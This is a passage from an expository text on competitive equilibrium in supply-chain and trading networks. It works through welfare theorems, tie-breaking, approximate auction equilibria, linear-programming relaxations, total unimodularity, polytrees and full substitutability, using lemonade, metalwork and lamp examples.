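The first and last equalities hold because payments cancel. The proof uses p only to compare the two plans agent by agent, so Y does not have to be an equilibrium at any prices, and nobody has to trade at p to carry it out.

With lemons at 6.5 and juice at 10.5, the comparison looks like this (the last column will matter later).

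| Agent | Cost or value | Gain from trading at 6.5 and 10.5 | Gain from trading at 6 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, picker | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Ann, picker | 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Abe, picker | 7 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Bob, squeezer | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Barb, squeezer | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Boris, squeezer | 6 | −2 | −3 |
| Chris, consumer | 12 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Carol, consumer | 11 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cindy, consumer | 7 | −3.5 | −2 |

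The positive gains in the third column add up to 10. Under any other plan, the total is lower by exactly what the agents give up. A third glass, for example, would reduce the total by 6, because Abe, Boris and Cindy would lose 0.5, 2 and 3.5. If Abe picked instead of Ann, he would lose 0.5 and she would forgo a gain of 0.5, so the total would drop by 1, which is also the difference between their costs.

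At any prices p, equilibrium or not, the sum of H(a, p) over all agents is an upper bound on the total surplus of a feasible plan. With lemons at 5 and juice at 10, the bound is 11, which no feasible plan can reach. At equilibrium prices, the bound equals the surplus of the equilibrium allocation, which is feasible, so no other feasible plan can have a larger surplus.

### The same prices support every optimal allocation

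Conversely, suppose p and X form an equilibrium and Y is another allocation with the same, maximal total surplus. Both ends of the comparison above are then equal, so the inequality in the middle must be an equality. The surpluses in Y can add up to the sum of the maxima only if every agent gets its own maximum. Each agent's part in Y is therefore a best choice at p, so Y is an equilibrium allocation at the same prices.

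For example, if Abe's cost were 6 instead of 7, either he or Ann could pick the second lemon for a total of 10. Whichever of them picks needs a price of at least 6, and the other stays out only if the price is at most 6, so lemons must cost exactly 6, and that price supports both plans.

Walsh and Wellman rely on this converse in their simulations. To find out whether a randomly generated network had equilibrium prices, they used a commercial solver to compute one surplus-optimal allocation and then look for prices that supported it. If the solver found none, they concluded that the network had no equilibrium. Without the converse, some other optimal allocation might still have had supporting prices.

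Economists call the optimality of equilibrium the first welfare theorem. The second welfare theorem is usually stronger than the converse proved here, because it guarantees supporting prices for every efficient allocation. Finster and colleagues restate both theorems for trading networks with fully substitutable preferences, and *Constrained Trading Networks* (2020) states both for its own model. For one-unit agents with complementary inputs, the converse establishes only that if equilibrium prices exist, they support all the optimal allocations.

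### What the proof relies on

The proof adds up surplus, measured in money, across agents, and it can fail when some of them are short of cash. Suppose a job shop has one free slot. A small firm values it at 20 but has only 12 in cash, and a large firm values it at 14. At a price of 13, the large firm buys the slot. This is an equilibrium because neither firm can afford anything it would prefer, but the slot goes to the firm that values it less. The inequality in the proof fails for the small firm, which would get a surplus of 7 in the optimal plan at this price but can afford a surplus of at most 0. The outcome is still Pareto optimal, a weaker property meaning that no change in who gets the goods and money would help one agent without hurting another. Here, the small firm cannot offer the 14 or more that the large firm would want for giving up the slot.

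An equilibrium is guaranteed to maximize surplus only if sellers also receive everything buyers pay. Suppose each glass of lemonade is taxed 3. Ann and Barb need at least 9 between them for a second glass, so Carol would have to pay at least 12, but she values it at 11. The market therefore produces one glass, and total surplus, including tax revenue, is 8 instead of 10. *The Structure of Equilibria in Trading Networks with Frictions* lists the absence of such frictions among the conditions for the first welfare theorem when preferences are not additive in money. Full substitutability is not on that list, although it is among the conditions for an equilibrium to exist. Complementary inputs can therefore prevent an equilibrium from existing, but they don't make an existing equilibrium inefficient.

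Trades must not affect anyone who has no say in them. If each glass of lemonade left peel that cost a neighbour 3 to clear away, two glasses would be worth 10 − 6 = 4 and one glass 8 − 3 = 5. The agents' conditions would not change, so they would still make two. One repair treats permission to dump peel as a good that the neighbour supplies at a cost of 3 a unit. Each squeezer would then need a lemon and a permission as complementary inputs.

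*When Do Markets Work?* (2026) studies markets in which effects of this sort pass between participants through networks. It proves that equilibrium is efficient if the networks satisfy a symmetry condition, and that no equilibrium is efficient if they do not. The paper compares this condition with a 2009 analysis by Arrow and Dasgupta, in which people compare their consumption and leisure with other people's. If the two comparisons enter preferences symmetrically, equilibrium can still be Pareto optimal. Such cases are benchmarks, and we should not expect them to arise by chance in a supply chain.

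The proof did not have to establish feasibility, because the definition of equilibrium requires it, but prices alone do not guarantee it. With lemons at 5 and juice at 10, the gains from every agent's best choice add up to the upper bound of 11. Those choices cannot all be carried out, because Bob and Barb both want a lemon and only Alice will pick one.

Finally, each agent must make its best choice, not just avoid a loss. With lemons at 6 and juice at 12, Ann could pick one lemon, Boris could squeeze it and Chris could drink the juice. All three would break even and the total surplus would be 0. Equilibrium rules this out because Alice and Bob would want to join. Each agent's choice must also be based on true costs and values. If Boris believed that squeezing cost him 2 instead of 6, he would displace Barb, and the plan would be optimal for the believed costs, but its actual surplus would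 be only 7.

The theorem doesn't limit how unequally the surplus is divided. The lemonade drinkers get 5 of the 10 at equilibrium prices of 6 and 9, but only 1 at 7 and 11. An optimal allocation also doesn't prove that the agents traded at equilibrium prices. Finster and colleagues construct a market in which one buyer and one seller could make either of two identical trades, and the seller has no costs. The buyer wants only one, so the seller's spare trade pushes both equilibrium prices to zero. In their negotiation game, though, the seller can hold out for a small positive price on the trade that goes ahead. The total surplus is the same, but the seller gets more than at equilibrium prices. The proof also takes equilibrium prices as given and doesn't explain how anyone would find them.

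### When prices leave agents indifferent

Lemons at 6 and juice at 9 satisfy every equilibrium condition. At these prices Ann gains nothing by picking and Barb gains nothing by squeezing, as the last column of the table shows, so each does equally well by not producing. Chris and Carol both want a glass, and only one of the four combinations of Ann's and Barb's choices is feasible.

| Ann | Barb | Lemons offered / wanted | Juice offered / wanted |
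|---|---|---|---|
| picks | squeezes | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| picks | stays out | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
| stays out | squeezes | 1 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| stays out | stays out | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 |

In the third row, the squeezer offering the second glass of juice cannot deliver it, because there is only one lemon. If Ann and Barb each tossed a coin to decide, the plan would work one time in four. The equilibrium consists of both the prices and the allocation, and Ann and Barb cannot tell from the prices of 6 and 9 alone which allocation to carry out. At 6.5 and 10.5 nobody is indifferent, so each agent has a single best choice, and these choices are compatible.

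Hsu, Morgenstern and colleagues (2015), in *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?*, measured how much excess demand such ties can cause. Their market has buyers and a fixed stock of goods but no producers. For each good, they count the buyers who have it among their best choices and subtract the supply, which gives the excess demand if every tied buyer chooses that good.

The worst-case example has n buyers and n goods, with one unit of each good. Each buyer values two goods at 1, its own particular good and a popular good that every buyer values. The lowest equilibrium prices are all zero, and at those prices every buyer may ask for the popular good, so excess demand is n − 1. Agreeing on tie-breaking rules beforehand helps little if each buyer's rule can use only the prices and that buyer's own values. When the popular good is chosen at random, the expected excess is (n − 1)/2 whatever the rules,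 or 50 units with 101 buyers.

The lowest equilibrium prices matter because natural bidding processes tend to end there. Ties at those prices are unavoidable. If only the buyers who receive a good wanted it at its current price, the price could fall slightly without changing anyone's choice, so it would not be the lowest. In the lemonade chain, the lemon price cannot fall below 6 because Ann would stop picking, and at 6 she is indifferent between picking and not picking.

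Hsu and colleagues then show that large excess demand at the lowest equilibrium prices requires a coincidence in buyers' values. They call values generic if no selection of them, added and subtracted, gives exactly zero. Any tiny continuous random disturbance makes values generic with probability 1. If each buyer wants one item and values are generic, excess demand at these prices is at most one unit per good, however large the supply. In the proof, they draw an arrow from good a to good b whenever a buyer who receives a would be equally happy with b. Each arrow gives an equation relating the two prices, so following the arrows expresses each price in terms of the buyers' values. Two arrows into the same good would give two expressions for its price, and subtracting one from the other would give a combination of values equal to zero, which genericity rules out.

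The loss of surplus is also limited. With m goods and no value above H, it is at most 2mH, regardless of the number of buyers, provided that buyers who are indifferent between something and nothing take something. Otherwise, they might all take nothing. The authors extend the bound on excess demand to a wider class of preferences for bundles. They also show in an appendix that equilibrium prices above the lowest can produce large excess demand, even with generic values.

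An excess of one unit is trivial for a good with a thousand units in stock, but it is a serious problem when the good is the job shop's only slot. In a supply chain, a wrong choice also affects other agents. If a picker stays out, the squeezer has no lemon and the drinker has no juice.

Two replies appeared the same year. In one, *Computing Walrasian Equilibria*, Paes Leme and Wong (2015) studied when market-clearing prices leave every buyer exactly one best choice. If the buyers regard the goods as substitutes, such prices exist exactly when there is only one optimal allocation, and then almost every set of equilibrium prices gives each buyer a single best choice. The bad cases that Hsu and colleagues found lie on the edges of the price range, as 6 and 9 do in the lemonade chain.

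One half of that result holds in any network and follows from the converse above. If there are two optimal allocations, the same prices support both, so any agent who acts differently in them has two best choices. For example, if Ann and Abe have the same cost of picking the second lemon, prices can't determine which of them picks it.

The other half fails when inputs are complementary. Suppose the consumer in the metalwork network valued the car at 13 instead of 20. The chain through T2 would still be the only optimal one, with a surplus of 3. But a car cannot cost less than 13 in equilibrium, so the only equilibrium prices are 4, 6 and 13. T1 is indifferent at these prices, so there are no interior prices to select the optimal chain.

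Cohen-Addad, Eden and colleagues (2015), in *The Invisible Hand of Dynamic Market Pricing*, studied buyers who arrive one at a time and choose any of their best options. In one of their examples, one buyer values item a at a large amount, say 100, and item b at 1, while the other values each at 1. Prices of 99 for a and 0 for b are equilibrium prices, but the first buyer gains 1 from either item. If that buyer arrives first and takes b, the other buys nothing, and the total value is 1 instead of 101.

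No fixed prices can guarantee more than two thirds of the best total. Suppose there are three buyers and three items, each buyer values two of the items at 1, and no two buyers like the same pair. If an item costs 1 or more, buyers may leave it unsold. If every item costs less than 1, the buyer who likes the two most expensive items may arrive first and take the cheaper of them. If the buyer who likes the most expensive and the cheapest items comes next, that buyer takes the cheapest, and both items the last buyer wants are gone. In either case, only two buyers may get an item they want, although all three could.

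They fix this by resetting the prices after each purchase, without knowing who will come next. After the first item in the ring is sold, both remaining buyers want one of the remaining items, but only one of them wants the other. The seller makes the less wanted item cheaper, and both get sold. They prove that such updates always reach the optimum when each buyer wants one item. They left open whether this holds for all buyers with substitutes preferences, and *A dual approach for dynamic pricing in multi-demand markets* (2021) restates the question. *A Two-Step Approach to Optimal Dynamic Pricing in Multi-Demand Combinatorial Markets* (2022) settles the case in which no buyer wants more than three items.

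Fixed prices can work if the seller steers indifferent buyers, but Teng and Wang (2026), in *Learning Anonymous Pricing for Online Resource Allocation*, point out that such prices are not truly anonymous, since the seller may treat two buyers at the same price differently. They prove that fixed prices come within any chosen fraction of the optimum if ties have probability zero and every resource is plentiful enough. If ties are possible, the seller can instead draw a price list at random for each buyer from a set prepared in advance. Neither result helps when a resource has only one unit, as with the metalwork.

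Teng and Wang also warn against judging prices by how close they are to the right ones, because when all buyers value an item almost equally, a price slightly too low attracts everyone and one slightly too high attracts no one. They therefore designed their method to get the quantity sold right.

### Nearly best choices

Auctions raise prices in steps, so they will usually miss exact equilibrium by a little. Walsh and Wellman define an approximate equilibrium that allows each agent a small missed gain but allows no mismatch in quantities. It has three kinds of tolerance: δb for each consumer, δs for each producer's output, and a λ for each input of each producer. An allocation and prices p form a λ-δ-competitive equilibrium if:

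- every agent's surplus is at least 0;
- every consumer's surplus is at least H(c, p) − δb;
- every producer's surplus is at least H(π, p) − δs − (the sum of its λs), and it has all its inputs if it is active;
- for every good, units supplied equal units acquired.

For example, with juice at 10.5 and lemons at 7.01, Abe could gain 0.01 by picking. The two-glass plan is then no longer an exact equilibrium, but it is an approximate one if δs is at least 0.01.

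The bound on lost surplus comes from repeating the earlier proof with these gaps included. Valued at prices p, an optimal allocation gives no agent more than H(a, p), and the approximate equilibrium gives each agent at least H(a, p) minus its tolerance. Payments cancel in both, so the difference in total surplus is at most the sum of all the tolerances:

lost surplus ≤ (sum over producers of δs and their λs) + (number of consumers) × δb.

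If every tolerance is zero, this is the exact theorem again.

For outcomes of Walsh and Wellman's auctions, the natural λ depends on the gap between an input's current price and its ask price, the amount a new buyer would have to beat. This gap can be wide, but they show that nobody trades a good whose gap exceeds one bid step. Raising that good's price to the ask price therefore changes no payment, and at the adjusted prices every λ can shrink to δb. The loss is then at most δs for each producer, plus δb for each producer's input and for each consumer.

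With bid steps of 0.01, the lemonade chain can lose at most 0.12 of its surplus of 10. The three pickers contribute 0.03 to this bound, the three squeezers, with one input each, 0.06, and the three consumers 0.03. The metalwork network can lose at most 0.08.

In both examples, the bound guarantees that no surplus is lost. All the costs and values are whole numbers, so the total surplus of any feasible plan is also a whole number, and a loss of at most 0.12 must be zero. For the lemonade chain, this holds with any bid step below 1/12. But if Ann's cost were 6 and Abe's 6.05, a bound of 0.12 would not rule out choosing Abe. The bound also grows with the number of agents, including idle ones, because an idle agent might have gained by trading. With a thousand pickers, squeezers and consumers, it would be 40.

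Finster and colleagues derive a similar bound that an observer could compute without knowing anyone's costs. Suppose that no agent in their negotiation game can gain by changing its own offers, and set the price of each failed trade halfway between the buyer's and the seller's offers. Each side's terms then improve by at most half the gap. Adding the two sides together shows that the surplus lost is at most the sum of the gaps on all failed trades.

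Walsh and Wellman's bound applies only if the auctions end in an approximate equilibrium. They prove that this happens exactly when no producer ends up in a dead end with an input it has to pay for. Such a dead end violates the first condition no matter how small the bid steps are.

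## Networks in which equilibrium prices always exist

Some networks with complementary inputs have no equilibrium prices. Equilibrium prices exist exactly when letting agents run at a fraction of capacity would not increase the total surplus. In some networks, this is true whatever the agents' costs and values are.

### The linear relaxation and its dual

The linear relaxation is the problem of maximising total surplus when agents may be active in fractions. Let x(π) be the level at which producer π runs, from 0 to 1, and let x(c, g) be the fraction of a unit of good g that consumer c gets. A producer at level 0.5 uses half a unit of each input and makes half a unit of output. The problem is to maximise

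(sum of v(c, g) × x(c, g)) − (sum of κ(π) × x(π))

subject to these limits:

- for every good, the amount used is no greater than the amount supplied;
- no producer runs above 1, no consumer gets more than one unit in all, and no level is negative.

Any feasible allocation satisfies these limits, with every level equal to 0 or 1, so the relaxation's maximum is at least the surplus of the best allocation and can be higher.

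Every linear maximisation problem has a companion minimisation problem, its dual, with one variable for each limit in the original. Here the dual has a variable p(g) for each good and a variable s(a) for each agent. The task is to minimise the sum of s(a) over all agents, subject to:

- s(π) ≥ p(g(π)) − (the sum of p(g) over its inputs) − κ(π) for every producer;
- s(c) ≥ v(c, g) − p(g) for every consumer and every good it would like;
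- no p(g) or s(a) is negative.

The right-hand sides are what the agents would gain by trading at prices p, so the smallest s(a) that the constraints allow is H(a, p), the largest surplus that agent a can get at those prices. The dual therefore finds the prices that minimize the sum of these surpluses. In the metalwork network, prices of 2, 7 and 15 give a sum of 1 + 3 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 13, which includes the 3 that T1 would like to earn. Prices of 5, 6.5 and 16 give the minimum, 10.

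The same quantity appears in other work. Finster and colleagues analyse price adjustment using the sum of the agents' best surpluses, because the prices that minimise it are the equilibrium prices whenever an equilibrium exists. In *A Practical Competitive Market Model for Indivisible Commodities*, Yang (2001) obtains the goods' prices and the agents' profits together as the optimal solution of a linear programme.

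### Whole-number optima

For any plan x, fractional or not, and any nonnegative prices p,

surplus of x = (sum of x(a) × a's gain from trading) − (sum of p(g) × the units of g left unused) ≤ sum of H(a, p).

If a consumer likes several goods, the first sum has a term for each good. The equality holds because payments cancel, except for units that are made but not used. The inequality holds because no agent can do better than H(a, p) at any level.

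In the plan from the start of the analysis, the job shop splits its metalwork between T1 and the assembler, and the consumer gets half a car. At prices of 5, 6.5 and 16, the job shop gains 4, T1 loses half of 0.5, the assembler gains half of 1.5 and the consumer gains half of 4. The total is 6.5, the same as when only costs and values were counted, and is below the bound of 10.

An equilibrium allocation reaches this bound at its equilibrium prices, as in the proof of the welfare theorem, so it is also optimal among the fractional plans that the relaxation allows.

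The converse uses the duality theorem of linear programming, which states that the maximum of the relaxation equals the minimum of the dual. Suppose the relaxation has an optimum X in which every level is 0 or 1, and let p solve the dual. The surplus of X then equals the sum of H(a, p), so nothing in the line above can be slack:

- an agent at level 1 gains exactly H(a, p), so taking part is a best choice for it;
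- an agent at level 0 has H(a, p) = 0, so staying out is a best choice for it;
- units go unused only if their price is zero.

These are the equilibrium conditions, except that some units may be unused, whereas a feasible allocation requires supply to equal use. A producer willing to supply a good at a price of zero must have zero cost of its own and free inputs, so it can stop producing without loss. Its suppliers may then have unwanted units, but those are also free, so the suppliers can stop too. Because the network has no cycles, this process ends, with no units unused.

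A network therefore has equilibrium prices exactly when its linear relaxation has a whole-number optimum. Bikhchandani and Mamer (1997), in *Competitive Equilibrium in an Exchange Economy with Indivisibilities*, established this test for economies where agents trade existing goods. Shapley and Shubik (1971) had already linked equilibrium to linear programming for markets where each buyer wants one item, and later authors kept using that link. According to *Minimal Regret Walras Equilibria for Combinatorial Markets* (2025), some newer existence proofs also show that a flow problem has a whole-number optimum.

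Bikhchandani and Mamer's agents may value every package differently, so their relaxation needs a variable for each pair of agent and package, and the number of variables soon becomes unmanageable. A one-unit producer's choice between producing and staying out needs only one variable, so a computer can solve the relaxation quickly even for a large supply chain. If the optimum is unique, one can tell from its levels whether equilibrium prices exist.

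### Why the prices are not negative

Prices are nonnegative because the limit on each good is an inequality. A good's price measures how much an extra unit would raise the maximum, and an extra unit cannot lower the maximum because it can go unused. If use had to equal supply exactly, some goods could have negative prices. For example, a producer may have to pay someone to take away a by-product such as scrap. In trading networks, a trade happens only if both sides agree to it, and its price may be any number, including a negative one.

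In the metalwork network, the lowest equilibrium price of metalwork equals the surplus gained from an extra unit, and the highest equals the surplus lost when a unit is destroyed. If the network received a second unit for free, T1 could make the transmission and total surplus would rise by 4, from 10 to 20 − 1 − 2 − 3 = 14. If instead the job shop's only unit were destroyed after the shop had paid its cost of 1, total surplus would fall by 11, from 10 to −1.

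### Determinants that rule out fractions

Checking for a whole-number optimum requires everybody's costs and values. To guarantee one without them, we need a property of the network alone. It concerns a table with a row for each good and a column for each agent, whose entries are the units the agent uses minus the units it supplies. For the lemonade chain, with one column standing for each kind of agent, it looks like this:

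| | Picker | Squeezer | Consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemons | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Juice | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A matrix is totally unimodular if every square block, formed from any rows and the same number of columns, has determinant 0, 1 or −1. Single entries count as blocks, so they must also be 0, 1 or −1, as they are in the lemonade matrix. A two-by-two block with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has determinant ad − bc. The lemonade matrix has three such blocks. The picker and squeezer columns give (−1)(−1) − (1)(0) = 1, the picker and consumer columns give −1, and the squeezer and consumer columns give 1, so the matrix is totally unimodular.

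The determinants matter because a linear problem always has an optimum at a corner of the set of permitted plans. At a corner, enough of the limits hold exactly to determine every level, so the levels solve a system of linear equations. Cramer's rule gives each level as one determinant divided by another. The right-hand sides of the limits are all 0 or 1, so the top determinant is a whole number, and if the bottom one is 1 or −1, the level is whole too. The rows that cap each agent at 1 don't affect this, since each contains a single 1. *The Multiple-partners Assignment Game with Heterogeneous Sales and Multi-unit Demands* studies a market in which buyers and sellers trade several units, and relies on the same fact that the corners of the set of possible assignments all have whole-number coordinates.

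The metalwork network has a bad block. T1 uses metalwork and supplies a transmission, while the assembler uses both:

| | T1 | Assembler |
|---|---|---|
| Metalwork | 1 | 1 |
| Transmission | −1 | 1 |

The determinant is (1)(1) − (1)(−1) = 2, so a corner can have coordinates of 1/2. If T1 and the assembler together use exactly one unit of metalwork, and T1 makes exactly as many transmissions as the assembler uses, then both must run at level 1/2, which is the plan that makes half a car. At a car value of 20, this plan is worth less than the chain through T2, so equilibrium prices exist for these numbers, but the network alone does not guarantee them.

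Walsh and Wellman convert a consumer who would accept any one of several goods into a consumer who wants a single good. Suppose a consumer values a red car at 20 and a blue one at 17. The conversion replaces this consumer with one who wants a new good, "a car for this customer", worth 20, and adds two imaginary producers. One turns a red car into the new good at no cost, and the other turns a blue car into it at a cost of 3. The choices and surpluses stay the same.

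### Producers with at most one input

Walsh and Wellman's first guarantee is that equilibrium prices exist, whatever the costs and values, in networks where no producer needs more than one unit of input.

Under that restriction, each column of the matrix has at most one 1 and at most one −1. Such a matrix is totally unimodular, which can be shown by checking the columns of any square submatrix. If a column is all zeros, the determinant is 0. If a column has a single nonzero entry, the determinant equals that of a smaller submatrix, up to sign, and the same argument applies again. Otherwise every column contains one 1 and one −1, so the rows sum to zero and the determinant is 0. The relaxation therefore has an integer optimum, and by the test above equilibrium prices exist.

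Walsh and Wellman's own proof takes a different route, building the prices up from zero. They start with a surplus-optimal allocation and raise a price whenever it is too low for some agent to keep to its part. In the lemonade chain the steps could go as follows:

1. Ann picks in the best plan and has a cost of 6, so lemons rise from 0 to 6.
2. Cindy gets no juice but would pay 7, so juice rises from 0 to 7.
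3. Barb squeezes, and needs 6 for the lemon and 3 for her work, so juice rises to 9.

Now no agent would gain by trading differently. Boris, for example, would have to pay 6 for a lemon and spend 6 squeezing it, but would receive only 9. The prices 6 and 9 are the lowest pair of equilibrium prices because each step raises a price only as far as every equilibrium requires.

The hard part of the proof is showing that prices never rise too far. Suppose we had started from the two-glass plan when Carol valued her glass at only 8. The same steps would raise the price of juice to 9, and Carol would refuse to buy. Tracing the increases back from Carol leads to Barb, who pushed up the price of juice, and then to Ann, who pushed up the price of lemons. If all three drop out, total surplus rises by 6 + 3 − 8 = 1, so the starting plan was not optimal. In general, whenever a price rises too far, the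 trail of increases contains a set of agents who could reverse their parts and create a better plan, which contradicts the choice of an optimal plan at the start.

The procedure depends on each producer having only one input. If the price of juice rises, lemons must cost more to keep an idle squeezer from producing, so one price increase can only require others. An idle producer with two inputs would stay out if either became expensive enough. The procedure then does not determine which price to raise, and raising one makes raising the other unnecessary.

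### Polytrees

Walsh and Wellman also show that equilibrium prices exist for every polytree, even with complementary inputs. A polytree is a directed graph with at most one path between any two points when the direction of the arrows is ignored.

The determinant argument is shorter for polytrees. Any square block of the matrix corresponds to a part of the network, which has no loops because a polytree has none. A graph without loops must have a point with at most one neighbour, and this point corresponds to a row or column of the block with at most one nonzero entry. If there is no nonzero entry, the determinant is 0. If there is one, it is 1 or −1, and removing its row and column leaves a smaller block of the same kind. The argument does not depend on the signs of the entries, so it does not matter whether a producer uses both goods or turns one into the other.

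The constructive proof shows more of what the prices are doing. Here is a network for making lamps.

| Agent | Needs | Makes or wants | Own cost or value | Part in the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | nothing | shade | cost 2 | active |
| S2 | nothing | shade | cost 5 | idle |
| B1 | nothing | base | cost 3 | active |
| B2 | nothing | base | cost 6 | idle |
| Lamp maker | shade and base | lamp | cost 1 | active |
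| Photographer | | shade | value 4 | gets nothing |
| Reader | | lamp | value 15 | buys |

The best plan has a surplus of 15 − 1 − 2 − 3 = 9. Using S2's shade for the lamp and selling S1's to the photographer would yield only 8.

Walsh and Wellman's procedure gives each good a lower bound of zero and no upper bound, picks any good as the root, and works inwards from the far ends of the tree. Each agent converts the bounds on its other goods into a bound on the good that lies towards the root. Active agents set limits that keep them from losing money:

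- a consumer who buys sets an upper bound equal to its value;
- an active producer sets a lower bound on its output, equal to the lower bounds on its inputs plus its own cost;
- if the root lies on the input side, the active producer instead sets an upper bound on that input, equal to the upper bound on its output minus its own cost and the lower bounds on its other inputs.

Prices must also keep idle agents from wanting to join. This reverses the bounds that active agents set, so an unserved consumer's value is a lower bound on the price of the good it wants, and an idle producer sets an upper bound on the price of its output.

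With the lamp as the root, S1 sets a lower bound of 2 on the price of a shade, the photographer raises it to 4, and S2 sets an upper bound of 5. A base must cost between 3 and 6. The lamp maker adds its own cost of 1 to the lower bounds of 4 and 3 and passes on a lower bound of 8 for the lamp. The reader sets an upper bound of 15. The procedure then prices the lamp at its lower bound, 8, and the shade and base at the lower bounds used to compute it, 4 and 3. At these prices the reader gains 7 and the lamp maker breaks even.

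Starting from the shade instead gives different prices. The reader will pay at most 15 for the lamp, so the lamp maker can pay at most 15 − 3 − 1 = 11 for a shade. S2's bound of 5 is tighter, so the range is still 4 to 5. The prices are now 4 for the shade, 3 for the base and 15 for the lamp, and the lamp maker keeps the 7 that the reader had before. Both sets of prices support the same plan, and the choice of root affects only how the surplus is divided.

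We must also check that a good's lower bound never exceeds its upper bound. Suppose the photographer valued a shade at 6 and we tried to support the plan that leaves the photographer out. The lower bound would be 6 and the upper bound 5. These bounds come from the photographer and S2, and if both switched from idle to active, total surplus would rise by 1. Walsh and Wellman show that whenever bounds cross, they can be traced back to a set of agents who could all switch, keeping the goods in balance and raising total surplus. This argument requires a network without loops. With a loop, tracing the two bounds back could lead to the same agent, who would then have to switch in two incompatible ways.

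### Repeated units and repeated recipes

Suppose the lamp needs two shades. Walsh and Wellman's network then has two arrows from the shade to the lamp maker. These are two paths between the same two points, so the network is no longer a polytree. The lamp maker's column in the matrix has an entry of 2, and this entry alone means the matrix is not totally unimodular. If only one shade can be made, the solution to the relaxation includes half a lamp.

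Calling the units "left shade" and "right shade" does not get around this. Any shade maker could supply either, so we would have to add two imaginary producers, one turning a shade into a left shade and the other into a right shade. Two paths would then lead from the shade to the lamp maker, one through the left shade and one through the right. The block for these three goods and the three producers connecting them would again have a determinant of 2.

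The lemonade chain is not a polytree either, since a lemon can reach the juice market through Bob or Barb, but it has equilibrium prices under the one-input guarantee. If a rival lamp maker enters with the same recipe and a different cost, the lamp network also has a loop, which runs from shade to base through one lamp maker and back through the other. Because of this loop and the lamp makers' complementary inputs, neither of Walsh and Wellman's guarantees applies.

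The matrix stays totally unimodular when a rival lamp maker joins. The rival's column is identical to the first lamp maker's, so any square block containing both columns has determinant 0, and all the other blocks are the same as before. Equilibrium prices are therefore still guaranteed to exist when any number of rivals with the same recipes join a polytree. This matters because requiring a strict polytree would rule out most competition between assemblers. The guarantee can fail when different recipes combine, as when T1 turns metalwork into the part that the assembler needs alongside metalwork.

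### Full substitutability in trading networks

*Stability and Competitive Equilibrium in Trading Networks* (Hatfield, Kominers and colleagues, 2011) gives a wider version of the one-input guarantee, based on agents' preferences rather than the shape of the network. In its model, each trade has its own price, and each agent has a value for every set of trades it could take part in. The value may be minus infinity for a set the agent cannot carry out, such as selling juice without having a lemon. Unlike a task dependency network, a trading network may contain loops.

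Full substitutability restricts how an agent responds to a price change when it has a single best choice both before and after the change. If some of its inputs become cheaper, it does not buy more of its other inputs or sell less. If the prices of some of its outputs rise, it does not sell more of its other outputs or buy less.

Hatfield and colleagues prove that a competitive equilibrium exists whenever every agent has such preferences, whatever the network looks like.

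Their proof turns the network into a labour market. Each agent becomes a firm, and each possible trade becomes a worker whom only that trade's buyer or seller would want to hire. If the buyer hires the worker, the trade goes ahead, and if the seller does, the seller keeps the good. Kelso and Crawford had shown in 1982 that market-clearing wages exist if firms regard workers as substitutes. These wages become the prices of the trades.

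The translation shows why single-input producers fit. Suppose Bob can buy one lemon and sell one glass of juice. Employing the lemon worker means buying a lemon, and employing the juice worker means keeping his glass off the market. Bob cannot deliver juice without a lemon, so he needs at least one of the two workers. Either will do, so they are substitutes. If Bob can choose among several pickers and several customers, he has more workers who can fill the same roles.

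The assembler must employ either the car worker, in which case it builds nothing, or both the metalwork and transmission workers, so those two are complements.

The trick of counting unsold goods as things the seller buys from itself is still useful. *Matching to two sides* (2025) treats markets in which central agents deal with one group on the left and another on the right. It replaces the right-hand trades with their opposites, finds an equilibrium in this modified market, and translates it back to the original. Full substitutability also covers some firms larger than one-unit agents. Hatfield, Kominers and colleagues (2019) describe a class of fully substitutable preferences for intermediaries with production capacity.

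Candogan and colleagues found a more direct proof, which also yields an algorithm. They construct a new network with a point for each pair of an agent and one of its trades. An arc connects the two points of each trade and carries one unit of flow if the trade takes place. Each agent's cost, as a function of the flows at its points, is minus its value for the corresponding trades. Full substitutability is equivalent to a discrete form of concavity in the agents' values. Flow problems with that property always have a whole-number optimum, just as problems with totally unimodular matrices do. The solution of the dual problem provides the prices.

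A flow in this network is optimal if and only if it has no improvement cycle, meaning a closed loop of changes that would reduce the cost. For example, if Abe picks the second lemon when Ann could pick it for 1 less, replacing his trade with hers is such a loop. The argument resembles Walsh and Wellman's trail of reversed agents. Hatfield and some of his co-authors had thought the likeness to ordinary flow problems was limited, because trading networks carry many different goods and preferences can be complex. Candogan and colleagues called these differences superficial. Their algorithm finds equilibrium prices in time polynomial in the size of the network.

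Under full substitutability, if two sets of prices are both in equilibrium, then taking the higher price for every trade also gives an equilibrium, and so does taking the lower. When equilibrium prices are bounded, there are therefore a lowest and a highest set. The metalwork prices lack this property. When the car costs 20, metalwork and the transmission can be priced at 11 and 6, or at 7.5 and 9.5. But at the higher price for each, 11 and 9.5, the assembler would lose 3.5. *Walrasian equilibrium* (2025) proves that equilibrium prices exist and have this structure in markets where each buyer wants one item. It defines a price-adjustment rule under which higher starting prices never lead to lower adjusted prices, and shows that the equilibrium prices are exactly those the rule leaves unchanged.

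### Why polytrees escape the need for substitutes

Hatfield and colleagues also prove a converse for markets with at least four agents, any two of whom can trade in either direction. If one agent's preferences are not fully substitutable, there are simple preferences for the others under which no equilibrium exists. The lamp maker's preferences are not fully substitutable, because it needs a shade and a base together, yet the lamp network always has equilibrium prices.

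The two results are compatible because the converse allows us to choose the lamp maker's trading partners and rivals. In Hatfield and colleagues' example, one buyer needs two items together and would pay 1 for the pair, while a rival would pay 3/4 for either. To keep the rival out, each item must cost at least 3/4, so the pair costs at least 3/2, which is more than the first buyer will pay. In the lamp network, such a rival would have to be connected to both the shade and the base, which would add a second path between them, so the network would no longer be a polytree. In a polytree, the lamp maker is the only link between its inputs, so no other agent can choose whichever of the two is cheaper.

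### Demand types

Equilibrium prices always exist in one-input networks and polytrees for the same reason, which concerns the directions in which demand can change. If a small price change makes T1 start producing, T1 buys one unit of metalwork and sells one transmission, so its demand for metalwork, transmissions and cars changes by (1, −1, 0). When the assembler starts producing, its demand changes by (1, 1, −1). Baldwin and Klemperer (2019) classify agents by such directions and call the set of directions a demand type. For one-unit producers, the directions are the columns of the matrix.

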